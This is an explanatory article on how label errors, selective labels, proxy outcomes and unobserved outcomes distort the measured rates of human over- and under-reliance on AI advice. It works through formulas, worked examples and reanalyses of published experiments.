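# Measurement error in studies of human reliance on AI advice: wrong labels, selectively observed outcomes and outcomes never observed

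## What a study of reliance on AI advice measures

A doctor reading a scan, a judge setting bail or a bank officer considering a loan may receive a recommendation from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, which they can follow or reject. Researchers call this behaviour reliance and distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude. Someone may distrust a system but follow it because time is short, or reject one recommendation from a system they generally trust.

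Earlier research mostly looked for ways to make people accept more AI advice. But people who accept all of an AI system's advice also accept its mistakes. Researchers have therefore turned to appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure that, they need a record of what was right in each case. This record may contain errors, cover only cases that somebody decided in a certain way, or not exist at all. Measurement error in these studies is the difference between the reliance rates a study reports and the rates it would have reported with a complete and correct record.

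### The two-stage design

In the standard experiment, a person decides alone, sees the AI's advice, and decides again. This design comes from older psychological research on human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" and remains responsible for the decision. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) used the design to define the measures that many later studies use. The data for each case are the initial decision, the advice, the final decision, and the label, which is the recorded answer the study uses to score the other three.

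In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues used hotel reviews, half of them deceptive. Participants judged each review genuine or deceptive and rated their confidence. They then saw the AI's classification and could revise their answer. Half of the participants also saw the most influential words highlighted. The analysis covered 199 people, who judged 16 reviews each and earned 12 cents for every correct decision. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the 16 reviews so that it was right on only eight, to make sure participants saw enough wrong advice.

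When a person's wrong final answer matches wrong advice, researchers who didn't record an initial decision can't tell whether the person gave up a correct answer because of the AI or would have made the same mistake alone. The initial decision is an imperfect stand-in for what the person would have decided without help. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people may anchor on their first answer, and that in many real settings nobody makes an independent decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. They instead study the concurrent design, in which people see the advice together with the case. If anchoring is strong, a two-stage experiment understates how readily people would follow the same advice in ordinary use.

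### The reliance rates and their formulas

If a person's initial decision matches the advice and they keep it, nobody can tell from the record whether they relied on the AI or on their own judgement. If they switch to another answer, they have followed neither. For these reasons, Schemmer and colleagues exclude all cases in which the initial decision matches the advice, as do von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. This leaves the disagreement cases, in which the initial decision differs from the advice and the person has to side with one or the other, or abandon both.

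Write h for the initial decision, a for the advice, f for the final decision and y for the label, and let N(…) be the number of cases that meet all the conditions in the brackets. Then:

Over-reliance rate = N(h ≠ a, a ≠ y, f = a) / N(h ≠ a, a ≠ y)

Correct AI-reliance rate (RAIR) = N(h ≠ a, a = y, f = a) / N(h ≠ a, a = y)

Correct self-reliance rate (RSR) = N(h = y, a ≠ y, f = y) / N(h = y, a ≠ y)

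The terms relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) come from Schemmer and colleagues. RAIR is the share of cases in which people switch to the advice when their initial answer is wrong and the advice is right. One minus RAIR is the under-reliance rate. RSR is the share of cases in which people keep their initial answer when it is right and the advice is wrong. Someone who always followed right advice and rejected wrong advice would score 1 on both.

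When a decision has only two possible answers, exactly one side of a disagreement is right, and the over-reliance rate equals one minus RSR. With three or more answers, both sides can be wrong, so this equality may not hold. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 participants sorted fictitious patients into common cold, influenza and dengue. If a patient had a cold, a participant might answer influenza and receive the advice dengue. That case belongs in the denominator of the over-reliance rate because the advice was wrong, but RSR's denominator excludes it because the participant was wrong too.

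The hotel-review results show why the two rates have to be read together. With plain advice, RAIR was 29.59% and RSR was 71.87%. That RSR implies an over-reliance rate of 28.13%, so participants switched to wrong advice about as often as they switched to right advice. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, which is doubtful because a person who seldom changes their mind gets a high RSR without judging the advice. With the influential words highlighted, RAIR rose to 38.87% and RSR changed little (69.45%), so the rate of switching to right advice was about eight percentage points higher than the rate of switching to wrong advice. The rise in RAIR was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05).

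### A running example

In a hypothetical study, people initially disagree with the AI's advice in 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers. The advice is right in 800 cases, and people switch to it in 70% of those. It is wrong in the other 200, and people switch to it in 20% of those.

| | Person switches to the advice | Person keeps the initial decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 560 (final decision right) | 240 (final decision wrong) | 800 |
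| Advice wrong | 40 (final decision wrong) | 160 (final decision right) | 200 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The final decision is right in 560 + 160 = 720 cases, an accuracy of 72%. The over-reliance rate is 40/200, or 20%, RAIR is 70% and RSR is 80%. These people distinguish good advice from bad fairly well, since they switch 70% of the time when the advice is right and 20% when it is wrong, a difference of 50 percentage points. They would still have been right more often, in 80% of cases, if they had always followed the AI. Neither accuracy figure describes the AI's accuracy in general, because the 1,000 cases exclude every case where the person and the AI agreed at the start.

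### Measures without a label, and comparisons of accuracy

Several common measures need no label. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the advice. As Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, it does not separate reliance from cases in which people's own judgement happened to match the AI's. The switch fraction avoids this by counting only changes from the initial decision to the advice. For numerical answers, the weight of advice is the distance from the initial to the final estimate divided by the distance from the initial estimate to the advice. Someone who first guesses 40, receives the advice 60 and settles on 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

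These measures all show how much people follow advice, but not whether they should have followed it. In the running example, the switch fraction is 60%, or 600 switches. If all 600 were to right advice, final accuracy would be 80% and over-reliance would be zero. If they included all 200 cases of wrong advice, final accuracy would be 40%.

Studies can also compare the accuracy of people who have the AI with that of people who do not. This comparison needs labels but no initial decisions, and it has a practical use, which is to measure whether the advice helps overall. It reveals little about judgement, however. Schoeffer and colleagues show that accuracy can rise merely because people follow more of a fairly accurate system's advice. If a new interface in the running example raised switching by ten percentage points, to 80% for right advice and 30% for wrong advice, final accuracy would rise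 from 72% to 78%, but the over-reliance rate would also rise, from 20% to 30%.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with four versions of an interface. Participants followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of trials when they saw one overall recommendation, and in 66.9% when they also saw separate advice for each type of input, with explanations. The share rose because participants followed the AI more often, not because they got better at spotting its errors. The AI was right in 75% of trials, so always following it would have scored 75%, higher than participants scored with any of the four versions.

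### What researchers do in practice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 peer-reviewed experiments with an objective measure of appropriate reliance, selected from 729 results in a search of two databases for studies since 2018. Twenty of the 22 used a sequential design, in which people decide before and after the advice. Four used a concurrent design, often alongside a sequential experiment in the same paper. Twenty studied novices, mostly crowd workers, and two studied people with relevant expertise. The average study had 309 participants, with a standard deviation of 274. Fifteen used a working AI system and seven used a simulated one. The table shows the review's counts of measures next to the values in the running example.

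| Measure | Needs a label | Value in the running example | Studies using it (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Yes | 72% | 16 |
| Over-reliance | Yes | 20% | 13 |
| RAIR | Yes | 70% | 10 |
| RSR | Yes | 80% | 9 |
| Under-reliance | Yes | 30% | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | No | 60% | 8 |
| Switch fraction | No | 60% | 8 |
| Weight of advice | No | 0.6 on average | 1 |

Measures without a label are probably more common in the wider literature than these counts suggest, because Raees and Papangelis left out studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching.

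Studies use the name "over-reliance" for different quantities. Ten of the 22 studies take what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, in which any final decision that matches wrong advice is over-reliance, whatever the person thought beforehand. Ten follow Schemmer and colleagues, and two use a scheme that classifies all eight combinations of right or wrong initial decision, advice and final decision. To see why the choice matters, suppose the running example came from a study with 1,000 further cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, both were wrong in 100 of them, and nobody changed their answer. On the traditional view, over-reliance would then be 140 out of 300, or 47%, although the advice changed no one's decision in the added cases.

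Studies also use different denominators. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) divides by the disagreement cases with wrong advice, as in the formula above, which would give 20%. Raees and Papangelis, in their appendix, divide by all disagreement cases, which gives 40 out of 1,000, or 4%. Over-reliance rates of 4% in one paper and 47% in another may therefore reflect identical behaviour.

The review's main categories cover measures, designs, participants, tasks and AI systems. How each study established the correct answer is not among them.

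### Three ways in which the label can fail

The label y appears in the numerator and denominator of all three rates. It determines whether the advice in a case counts as right or wrong, and so which rate the case belongs to.

Label noise means that a label differs from the truth it is supposed to record. In the hotel-review experiment, the reviews labelled deceptive are certain to be so because crowd workers wrote them for that purpose, but the reviews labelled genuine could include paid reviews that were already in the source. Suppose that one of these was fake, that the AI classified it as deceptive, and that a participant who had first called it genuine switched to the AI's answer. The participant was right to switch, so the case belongs in both the numerator and the denominator of RAIR. The study instead treats the advice as wrong and counts the switch as over-reliance, which removes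 a success from RAIR and adds a failure to another rate. A label can also be accurate but record something other than the outcome of interest, as when re-arrest is used as a proxy for crime.

Selective labels are outcomes that exist only for cases decided in a certain way. Loan approval, one of the tasks in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, produces them when the decisions are real, because a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends the money. An officer might first want to grant a loan and then be advised to refuse it. If the officer switches, there is no loan and no label, so the case drops out of both the numerator and the denominator of the over-reliance rate. If the officer grants the loan anyway, the bank eventually learns the outcome. Every labelled case is therefore one in which the officer resisted the advice, and the measured over-reliance rate for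 advice to refuse is 0% however often officers followed it. When officers first want to refuse a loan and are advised to grant it, only the cases in which they switch have labels, so the measured rate is 100%. An experimenter can avoid this by using old loan files with known outcomes, but those files cover only applicants whom an earlier officer accepted.

Statisticians call the results that would follow from each possible decision in a case its potential outcomes. In the loan case, these are whether the applicant would repay if the bank lent and how they would fare if it refused. The bank can make only one of these decisions, so at most one potential outcome occurs and no record can contain both. Calling a refusal a mistake is therefore a claim about what would have happened if the bank had lent.

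An outcome is unobserved when no case in the study reveals it. It may be impossible to measure directly, lie too far in the future, or belong to a decision that nobody took. Advice on personal matters is a clear example. Suppose a woman who intends to leave her job asks a chatbot whether she should, reads its arguments for staying, and stays. As *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes, such questions may have no single correct answer. Even if hers has one, it depends on how her life would have gone had she left. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance in these settings by its results, sometimes weeks later, and calling it over-reliance when a person relied on the AI and did not get the outcome they wanted. By that definition, she over-relied if she is unhappy in the job a year later, even if leaving would have made her unhappier.

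In the formulas, y is then missing from every case. If the 1,000 cases of the running example were of this kind, a researcher would still know that people switched in 600 of them, but not that the advice was right in 800 and wrong in 200. Without that split, the researcher could not calculate the denominators of the over-reliance rate, RAIR or RSR.

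## Deciding what counts as a correct decision

To score a decision, a researcher has to state the target outcome, which is what the decision-maker is trying to predict or bring about, and compare it with the label. The two hardly differ in many laboratory tasks, such as estimating the nutrients in a meal, where the right answer does not depend on why anyone wants to know. But a social worker deciding whether to investigate a report of abuse wants to know whether a child is in danger. No database records that, so a study of such decisions has to use a recorded event as a proxy.

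Few experiments deal with this difference. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) extended an earlier review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions to 2022, leaving out those on language tasks. Of the 72 remaining studies, 66 treated the proxy and the target as the same thing. Those 66 also assumed that the person and the AI had the same information and that the decision did not affect the outcome. These assumptions do little harm in a task about the nutrients in a meal, but they become a problem when someone uses the results to predict how well social workers or judges will use AI advice.

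### Overrides that look like mistakes

When a person rejects advice that agrees with the label, the usual measures count this as under-reliance. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, argue that the person may have been right about a target that the label, a proxy, does not capture. Decision-makers reason about broad concepts such as creditworthiness or risk to society, while AI models predict narrow outcomes that are recorded.

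Construct validity is how well a recorded measure captures the idea it stands for. Loan default is a poor measure of creditworthiness when a natural disaster causes the default. Re-arrest is a poor measure of risk to society when police make unwarranted arrests or fail to detect crimes.

One example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps staff in a Pennsylvania county decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool predicts whether a child will be placed in foster care within two years. Social workers have reported that they override it partly because they are concerned with the child's near-term safety rather than longer-term placement.

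Another example is judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Re-arrest is more common among young people, so a tool that predicts re-arrest tends to rate them as high-risk. But judges often hold young defendants less responsible because of their age, and sometimes release them against the tool's advice. If police then arrest the defendant again, a study that uses re-arrest as its label counts the release as under-reliance.

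Guerdan and colleagues take both examples from earlier research. The examples show that social workers and judges had a different target from the tool's, but not how often their overrides were correct. The two disagreements also differ in kind, because whether a child is in danger is a question of fact, even if it is hard to answer, while whether youth should count in a defendant's favour is partly a question of values, which no later event can settle.

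Guerdan and colleagues sort the possible cases into three overlapping circles: cases where the target outcome occurs, cases where the proxy occurs, and cases where the person acts. The circles form seven regions, R1 to R7. The table applies them to child welfare, with serious abuse as the target and placement in care as the proxy. In R5 and R7, only the proxy occurs or only the worker acts.

| Region | Serious abuse | Placement in care | Worker investigates | Effect of scoring the worker against placement |
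|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Yes | No | No | An error counts as correct |
| R2 | Yes | Yes | No | An error counts as an error |
| R3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | A correct decision counts as correct |
| R4 | Yes | No | Yes | A correct decision counts as an error |
| R5 or R7 | No | Yes | No | A correct decision counts as an error |
| R6 | No | Yes | Yes | An error counts as correct |
| R5 or R7 | No | No | Yes | An error counts as an error |

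The argument about under-reliance mainly concerns R4. The tool rates a child as low-risk, the worker investigates anyway, and the child has suffered abuse but never enters care. The worker was right, but the study counts the override as a failure to follow correct advice. Guerdan and colleagues warn that an organisation might then press its staff to follow the tool more often. In R2, however, more reliance on the tool would help, because placement captures cases of abuse that workers miss.

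R1 and R6 contain errors that the proxy does not reveal. In R1, the worker misses the abuse and the proxy does not record it, so a team that performs perfectly by the study's measure will still miss such cases. In R6, a child enters care although no serious abuse occurred. If the tool advised against investigating and the worker investigated anyway, the worker should have followed the advice, but the placement makes rejecting it look correct. Guerdan and colleagues say that a study may mistake this for over-reliance, but under the formulas given earlier it would count as correct self-reliance.

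The diagram doesn't show how many cases fall into each region. To place a case, a researcher has to know whether serious abuse occurred, which is what the proxy was meant to stand in for.

### Decisions that change the outcome

Suppose a social worker investigates a family, the family gets help, and no abuse follows. In the records, this family looks the same as one whose child was never in danger. This is called an intervention effect, because the decision has changed the outcome that the study later uses as a label.

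For example, suppose the AI warns about 100 families that workers had initially meant to leave alone, and that without an investigation, abuse would follow in 60 of them. The workers follow every warning, and their investigations prevent abuse in 40 of the 60 families, so abuse occurs in 20. A study that scores the warnings against what happened counts 20 as right and 80 as wrong, and reports 80 cases of over-reliance, although only 40 of the warnings were false. If the investigations had prevented all 60 cases of abuse, the study would have counted every switch as over-reliance.

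When placement in care is the label, the error can also go the other way. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues note that records show placement only for families the county investigates. Following a warning by investigating the family therefore makes possible the placement that would confirm the warning.

Interventions also affect the advice itself. A model trained on past records learns that families like those social workers helped had good outcomes, so it underestimates the danger to the families who benefited most. If a worker sees a low-risk rating for such a family, investigates anyway and prevents abuse, the worker has made a good decision. But the records show no abuse, so the rating looks right and the worker appears to have under-relied on it.

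To avoid this confusion, a researcher has to say which decision the target outcome would follow. *Ground(less) Truth* distinguishes two kinds of policy. In selective intervention, an organisation helps people who would be at high risk without help, so the target is what would happen if nobody intervened. In selective opportunity, an organisation grants something such as a loan or release on bail, and the target is what would happen if it did. Statisticians can correct for proxies whose errors depend on the decision only under further assumptions.

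A correct prediction about risk may not be enough to determine which decision is right. If a child is in danger but an investigation would make no difference, following an accurate warning does not help. The right decision depends on how an investigation would change the outcome and on the burden it would place on the family and the county.

### Telling a different target from a poor override

If a different target can make one override correct, the same argument could be used to defend any override. A judge who ignores a risk score out of habit or prejudice can also claim to have been considering a broader goal. In the running example, people keep their initial decision in 240 of the 800 cases in which the advice is right. If a researcher accepted that all 240 were correct judgements about some other target, no behaviour could count as under-reliance, and RAIR would rise from 70% to 100%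 and final accuracy from 72% to 96%.

Guerdan and colleagues call for ways to tell whether an override reflects under-reliance or a problem with the label, but leave this to later research. Three kinds of evidence would help.

The reasons people give are the easiest to collect. They are more convincing if people write them down before anyone knows the outcome, since people can easily find a justification afterwards. They should also match the pattern of overrides. If judges say they release defendants against advice because the defendants are young, they should do so more often for young defendants than for older ones with the same risk score. Otherwise, youth does not explain the overrides.

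The Oracle Test, a thought experiment, can make a social worker's reasons for overriding a tool more precise. As *Ground(less) Truth* describes it, Chouldechova and colleagues ask what concerns would remain if a model could predict the proxy perfectly. A social worker who would then follow the tool doubts its current accuracy, while one who would still override it objects to the choice of proxy.

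A second proxy provides evidence that does not depend on what people say. Besides placement in care, child welfare agencies may record whether an investigation confirmed the abuse, whether someone reported the family again, and whether the child went to hospital. Guerdan and colleagues recommend training a model on one such outcome and testing it on the others. Researchers could test overrides similarly. Among children whom the tool rated as low-risk and who never entered care, they could compare those whom workers chose to investigate with those whom they did not. If the workers were responding to real danger, hospital admissions for injury should be more common among the children they investigated. The comparison fails if the second proxy has the same fault as the first. For example, re-arrest and later conviction both depend on which crimes the police detect.

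Later outcomes can show whether people's judgements predict the harm they say they are concerned about. A measure has predictive validity if it correlates with a later outcome known to be related to the target, and discriminant validity if it does not correlate with an unrelated one. For example, overrides of AI advice would have both kinds of validity if they predicted serious injury but not missed dental appointments.

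The first of these tests is complicated because a successful investigation prevents the injury that would have shown it was needed. Overrides in the other direction are easier to interpret, because when a worker decides not to investigate a family despite a warning, no investigation affects the outcome. Frequent injuries among these children would therefore be evidence against the worker's judgement.

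None of this evidence determines whose target should count. According to *Ground(less) Truth*, the developers of the Allegheny tool wanted to assess the underlying risk of maltreatment before the county intervenes, while the social workers were thinking about immediate safety, so an override can be right for one purpose and wrong for the other. A researcher can score the same decisions against both targets, but choosing between them is up to the county and the courts. Similarly, a study can establish whether a judge treats young defendants consistently, but not whether the law should be more lenient towards them.

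### Sound decisions with bad outcomes

Even when a label records the right outcome, a good decision can turn out badly through bad luck. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a patient who chooses the best doctor and still has a bad result. It also describes two loan applicants with identical files. The AI rates both as unlikely to default, but one of them does. By the usual definition, the loan officer should have followed the advice for the applicant who repaid and rejected it for the one who defaulted, although nothing in the files distinguished them.

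Fok and Weld call the usual approach outcome-graded reliance and propose replacing it with strategy-graded reliance. Under their definition, a person relies on the AI appropriately if they follow it when it is more likely than they are to be right, and reject it otherwise. Suppose a person has been right in 60% of past cases and the AI in 99.999%. If the person is unsure about a new case, they should follow the AI's advice, even if it turns out to be wrong.

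How far the two approaches differ depends on the task. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, a person can check the path quickly. Someone who accepts a path that runs through a wall has made an avoidable mistake, so it is fair to score them against the correct answer. But when people predict re-arrest or loan default, they cannot yet know the answer. Judging whether a hotel review is genuine falls between these cases, because the text may not be enough to tell.

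Suppose each case has two possible answers, the advice is right in 70% of the cases where it disagrees with a person's own answer, and people cannot tell which cases those are. They can then choose only how often to follow the advice.

| Share of cases in which the person follows the advice, at random | Final accuracy | Over-reliance rate | Under-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 100% | 0% |
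| 80% | 62% | 80% | 20% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 30% |
| 0% | 30% | 0% | 100% |

Suppose the advice is right in 70% of cases and someone follows it at random 70% of the time. They follow right advice in 49% of cases (0.7 × 0.7) and reject wrong advice in 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so they are right in 58%. Always following the advice gives 70% accuracy, the best possible result for someone who can't tell right advice from wrong, but also an over-reliance rate of 100%. A training course that persuaded people to follow the advice only 70% of the time, at random, would therefore reduce over-reliance by 30 percentage points and accuracy by 12, and researchers who measured only over-reliance would judge it a success.

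Reporting the under-reliance rate as well shows the trade-off, but not which policy is better. The two error rates add up to 100% in every row, so all four policies would get the same score on an index that weighted them equally. To recover accuracy, a researcher has to weight RAIR by the share of cases in which the advice is right (70%) and RSR by the share in which it is wrong (30%).

People with similarly good reliance rates can also differ greatly in ability. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right 80% of the time and Blake 50%. The AI is right only 10% of the time, but it explains its answers so well that both can always tell when it is right. They accept its right answers and solve the remaining cases themselves. Both rely on the AI almost perfectly by the usual definition, but Avery is now right 82% of the time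 and Blake 55%.

Strategy-graded reliance also leaves open what information people should use to judge how likely the AI is to be right. If they use only its past accuracy, they will always follow it or always ignore it, so the team can never do better than its stronger member. To do better, they need information that distinguishes between cases. They might know that the AI has trouble with certain kinds of case, or that its positive answers are more reliable than its negative ones. Fok and Weld list these possibilities but do not give a way to calculate how well someone has used them. They suggest that researchers either adopt the strategy-graded definition or stop using the term "appropriate reliance", and consider overall performance a better goal.

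### A rational benchmark

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns the strategy-graded idea into calculations. It begins with a contradiction in earlier research. Teams of people and AI systems often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people should follow the AI more. Yet when researchers applied the usual definition, they found that most of the loss came from people accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should follow it less.

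The second row of the table above shows how both can be true. A person who follows the advice in 80% of cases accepts wrong advice in 24% of all cases and rejects right advice in 14%. Most of their errors therefore count as over-reliance, but they would be right more often if they always followed the advice.

Guo and colleagues avoid this by comparing people with an imaginary rational decision-maker. For each case, this decision-maker sees the case itself, the person's own answer and the AI's advice, and then chooses between the two answers. She knows how often each is right for cases that look like this one, but not how this particular case will turn out. A scoring rule assigns a payoff to each result. In the simplest version, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer 0, so the average payoff is the accuracy. The framework uses the following quantities:

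- The **reliance level** is the share of disagreement cases in which a decision-maker chooses the AI's answer. For participants, this is the switch fraction.
- The **rational baseline**, R∅, is the better of two average payoffs: that from always following the AI and that from always following the person's own answer.
- The **rational benchmark**, R, is the average payoff of the rational decision-maker when she chooses separately in each case. Her reliance level is the appropriate one. People who follow the AI more often than she does over-rely on it, and people who follow it less often under-rely.
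- The **value of complementation**, Δ, is R − R∅, the most that anyone could gain by combining the two answers.
- The **mis-reliant benchmark**, Rm, is the best average payoff that the rational decision-maker could achieve if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real participants did.
- **Behavioural performance**, B, is the average payoff that the participants achieved.

The gap between R and B then divides into two parts:

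Reliance loss = (R − Rm) / Δ

Discrimination loss = (Rm − B) / Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

To apply this to the running example, we need to specify what people could have used to tell the cases apart. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 files have a page missing. The advice is right for all 700 complete files but for only 100 of the 300 incomplete ones, so the total is still 800. Suppose also that participants switch to the advice for 540 of the complete files and 60 of the incomplete ones, and that the advice is right for 20 of those 60. This gives 560 right and 40 wrong switches, as in the original table.

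| Quantity | How it arises | Value |
|---|---|---|
| R∅ | Always follow the AI | 80% |
| R | Follow the AI in the 700 complete cases only | 90% |
| Δ | R − R∅ | 10 points |
| Rm | Follow the AI in 600 of the complete cases | 80% |
| B | What participants achieved | 72% |
| Reliance loss | (90 − 80) / 10 | 1.0 |
| Discrimination loss | (80 − 72) / 10 | 0.8 |

The rational decision-maker follows the advice in 70% of cases and the participants in 60%, so by this definition they under-rely on the AI. Following the advice too seldom lowers their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and following it in the wrong cases lowers their accuracy by another 8. The usual measures give an over-reliance rate of 20% and an under-reliance rate of 30%, which don't show whether people should follow the AI more or less. Even the rational decision-maker, who does as well as the available information allows, would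 have an under-reliance rate of 12.5% by the usual measure, because she rejects the advice in 100 of the 800 cases where it is right.

Measuring losses in payoffs also accounts for how much a mistake matters. If the person and the AI were both guessing, any reliance level would give the same poor result, so it would be misleading to criticise someone for a level of 90%. The scoring rule can also penalise some errors more than others. A county that regards a missed case of abuse as ten times worse than a needless investigation can set the payoffs to reflect that, which will change the appropriate reliance level.

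Neither loss can be divided by Δ when Δ is zero, as in the example where nothing distinguishes the cases and R and R∅ are both 70%. The losses can still be given in percentage points. A person who follows the advice at random in 70% of cases loses 12 points, all from following it too seldom.

### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. They present the payoffs in charts, so the results give only the order and approximate size of the differences.

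Lai and Tan's experiment used hotel reviews, like the one by Schemmer and colleagues. Guo and colleagues examined the five versions in which participants saw the AI's classification, sometimes with an explanation or a statement of the AI's accuracy. The AI alone did better than participants in all five. The rational benchmark was only slightly above the AI's score, so even ideal use of people's judgements would have added little. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI can do better together. A small Δ also makes the scaled losses large and sensitive to sampling error.

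In the same experiment, people who saw the AI's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw a heatmap of influential words, but a similar reliance loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people tell when the AI would do better than they would. The figure was the same for every review, so it could help them do this only by giving them something to compare with their own confidence.

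Bansal and colleagues had people answer multiple-choice questions from the law school admission test with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. The advice came either without an explanation or with one of three kinds of explanation. In every condition, people with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone, but explanations didn't significantly improve performance over advice without them. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely too much on the AI, because they improved performance when the AI was right and worsened it when the AI was wrong.

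The reanalysis supports a different explanation. Participants did follow the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would, but this caused very little of their loss. Nearly all of it was discrimination loss, meaning they followed the AI on the wrong questions. Telling people to trust the AI less would therefore have achieved little. Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that help people recognise where the AI is likely to fail.

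The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some made their own prediction before seeing the AI's advice, while others saw the advice from the start. Fogliato and colleagues had found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups, but Guo and colleagues found that those who predicted first had a smaller reliance loss and a slightly larger discrimination loss. This adds to the doubt about whether two-stage experiments show how people rely on AI in ordinary use. The finding about reliance loss is uncertain, however, because in an appendix to one version of the paper, Guo and colleagues repeat the analysis with a different approximation and describe the effect in the opposite direction, although they state that all the conclusions hold.

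Participants in this experiment gave both a yes-or-no prediction and a probability of re-arrest, and Guo and colleagues report that they did better with probabilities. Part of that difference may come from the scoring rule, which is one minus the squared error. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.75, while someone who guessed yes or no at random would average 0.5. Comparing people with and without the AI is more informative, and those with it scored clearly higher on probabilities but not on yes-or-no answers.

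### What the benchmark assumes

The framework requires a person's own answer for every case, and the published version specifies that they give it before seeing the AI's advice. The framework also assumes that they consider the advice before making the final decision. If they ignore it or accept it without thinking, Guo and colleagues regard the measured reliance as inaccurate. So far, the framework covers only choices between two answers, not numerical estimates, where people often settle on a value between their own and the AI's.

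The rational benchmark is harder to estimate than to define because estimating it requires knowing how often the AI and the person are right on similar cases, and in tasks such as reading reviews, every case is different. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower limit for it.

They calculate the upper limit by treating the results in the data as the whole truth about each kind of case. When every case is unique, the rational decision-maker then effectively knows how each one turned out. This holds people to a standard they could not have met, which is the problem the framework was meant to solve, and some of what looks like discrimination loss may be bad luck. They calculate the lower limit by grouping similar cases and letting the rational decision-maker learn only from group averages. They use the upper limit in their main analysis and report that the lower limit leads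 to the same conclusions. The finding that discrimination loss dominates in the law school questions is therefore more reliable than any estimate of its size.

In real workplaces, people may also know things that are not in the data. For example, a social worker may have heard fear in a caller's voice. If this knowledge affects the final decision but not the initial answer the researcher records, the worker can do better than the supposed upper limit. The benchmark is more reliable in laboratory experiments, where the researcher controls what participants see.

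Finally, every payoff in the framework depends on the label, so researchers without one need a different method. When the label is a poor proxy, the rational decision-maker is rational only about the proxy. In the re-arrest experiment, that means the person who best predicts re-arrest. If researchers applied the same benchmark to real judges, a judge who released young defendants because of their age would show a reliance loss, a discrimination loss or both, however well the judge applied the law.

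## How wrong labels distort measured reliance

Even when researchers have chosen the right target, some of their labels may be wrong. Random label errors hardly change some measures of reliance but greatly inflate others. If the labels contain the same errors as the AI's advice, harmful advice can look helpful.

### Random label errors

The simplest assumption is that every label has the same probability e of being wrong, whatever the advice, the person's decision or the difficulty of the case. If there are two possible answers, a study with a wrong label scores right advice as wrong and wrong advice as right. The cases scored as "AI wrong" therefore include both real AI errors and cases where the advice was right but the label was wrong.

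In the running example, people disagree with the AI in 1,000 cases, and the advice is right in 800 of them. If 10% of labels are wrong, the cases divide as follows.

| | Cases | Switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice wrong, label correct | 180 | 36 |
| Advice right, label wrong | 80 | 56 |
| **Scored "AI wrong"** | **260** | **92** |
| Advice right, label correct | 720 | 504 |
| Advice wrong, label wrong | 20 | 4 |
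| **Scored "AI right"** | **740** | **508** |

The measured over-reliance rate is 92/260, or 35%, although the true rate is 20%. The measured correct AI-reliance rate (RAIR) is 508/740, or 69%, almost the same as the true 70%. The over-reliance rate is distorted more because fewer cases have wrong advice. Mislabeling a tenth of the cases in each group puts 80 cases with right advice among the 260 labeled wrong, but only 20 cases with wrong advice among the 740 labeled right.

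For the general formulas, let p be the share of disagreement cases in which the advice is right, r the true RAIR and o the true over-reliance rate:

Measured over-reliance rate = [(1 − p)(1 − e)o + p·e·r] / [(1 − p)(1 − e) + p·e]

Measured RAIR = [p(1 − e)r + (1 − p)e·o] / [p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e]

Both measured rates are weighted averages of the two true rates, so random label errors pull them towards each other. In the example, the gap between switching to right and to wrong advice shrinks from 50 percentage points to 33, so people seem worse at telling right advice from wrong than they are. Even people who followed all the right advice and rejected all the wrong advice would have a measured over-reliance rate of 31% (80/260). The rates stay the same only if people switch equally often whether the advice is right or wrong.

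With more than two possible answers, a wrong label still makes right advice look wrong every time, but it makes wrong advice look right only if the label and the advice give the same wrong answer. The over-reliance rate is therefore still the more vulnerable of the two.

### Why the distortion grows with the AI's accuracy

An accurate AI makes few errors, so even a small number of wrong labels can outnumber them. In the next table, only the accuracy of the advice changes. Every row has a label error rate of 10%, a true over-reliance rate of 20% and a true RAIR of 70%.

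| Advice right in disagreement cases | Label errors among cases scored "AI wrong" | Measured over-reliance rate | Measured RAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 25% | 65% |
| 80% | 31% | 35% | 69% |
| 95% | 68% | 54% | 70% |
| 99% | 92% | 66% | 70% |

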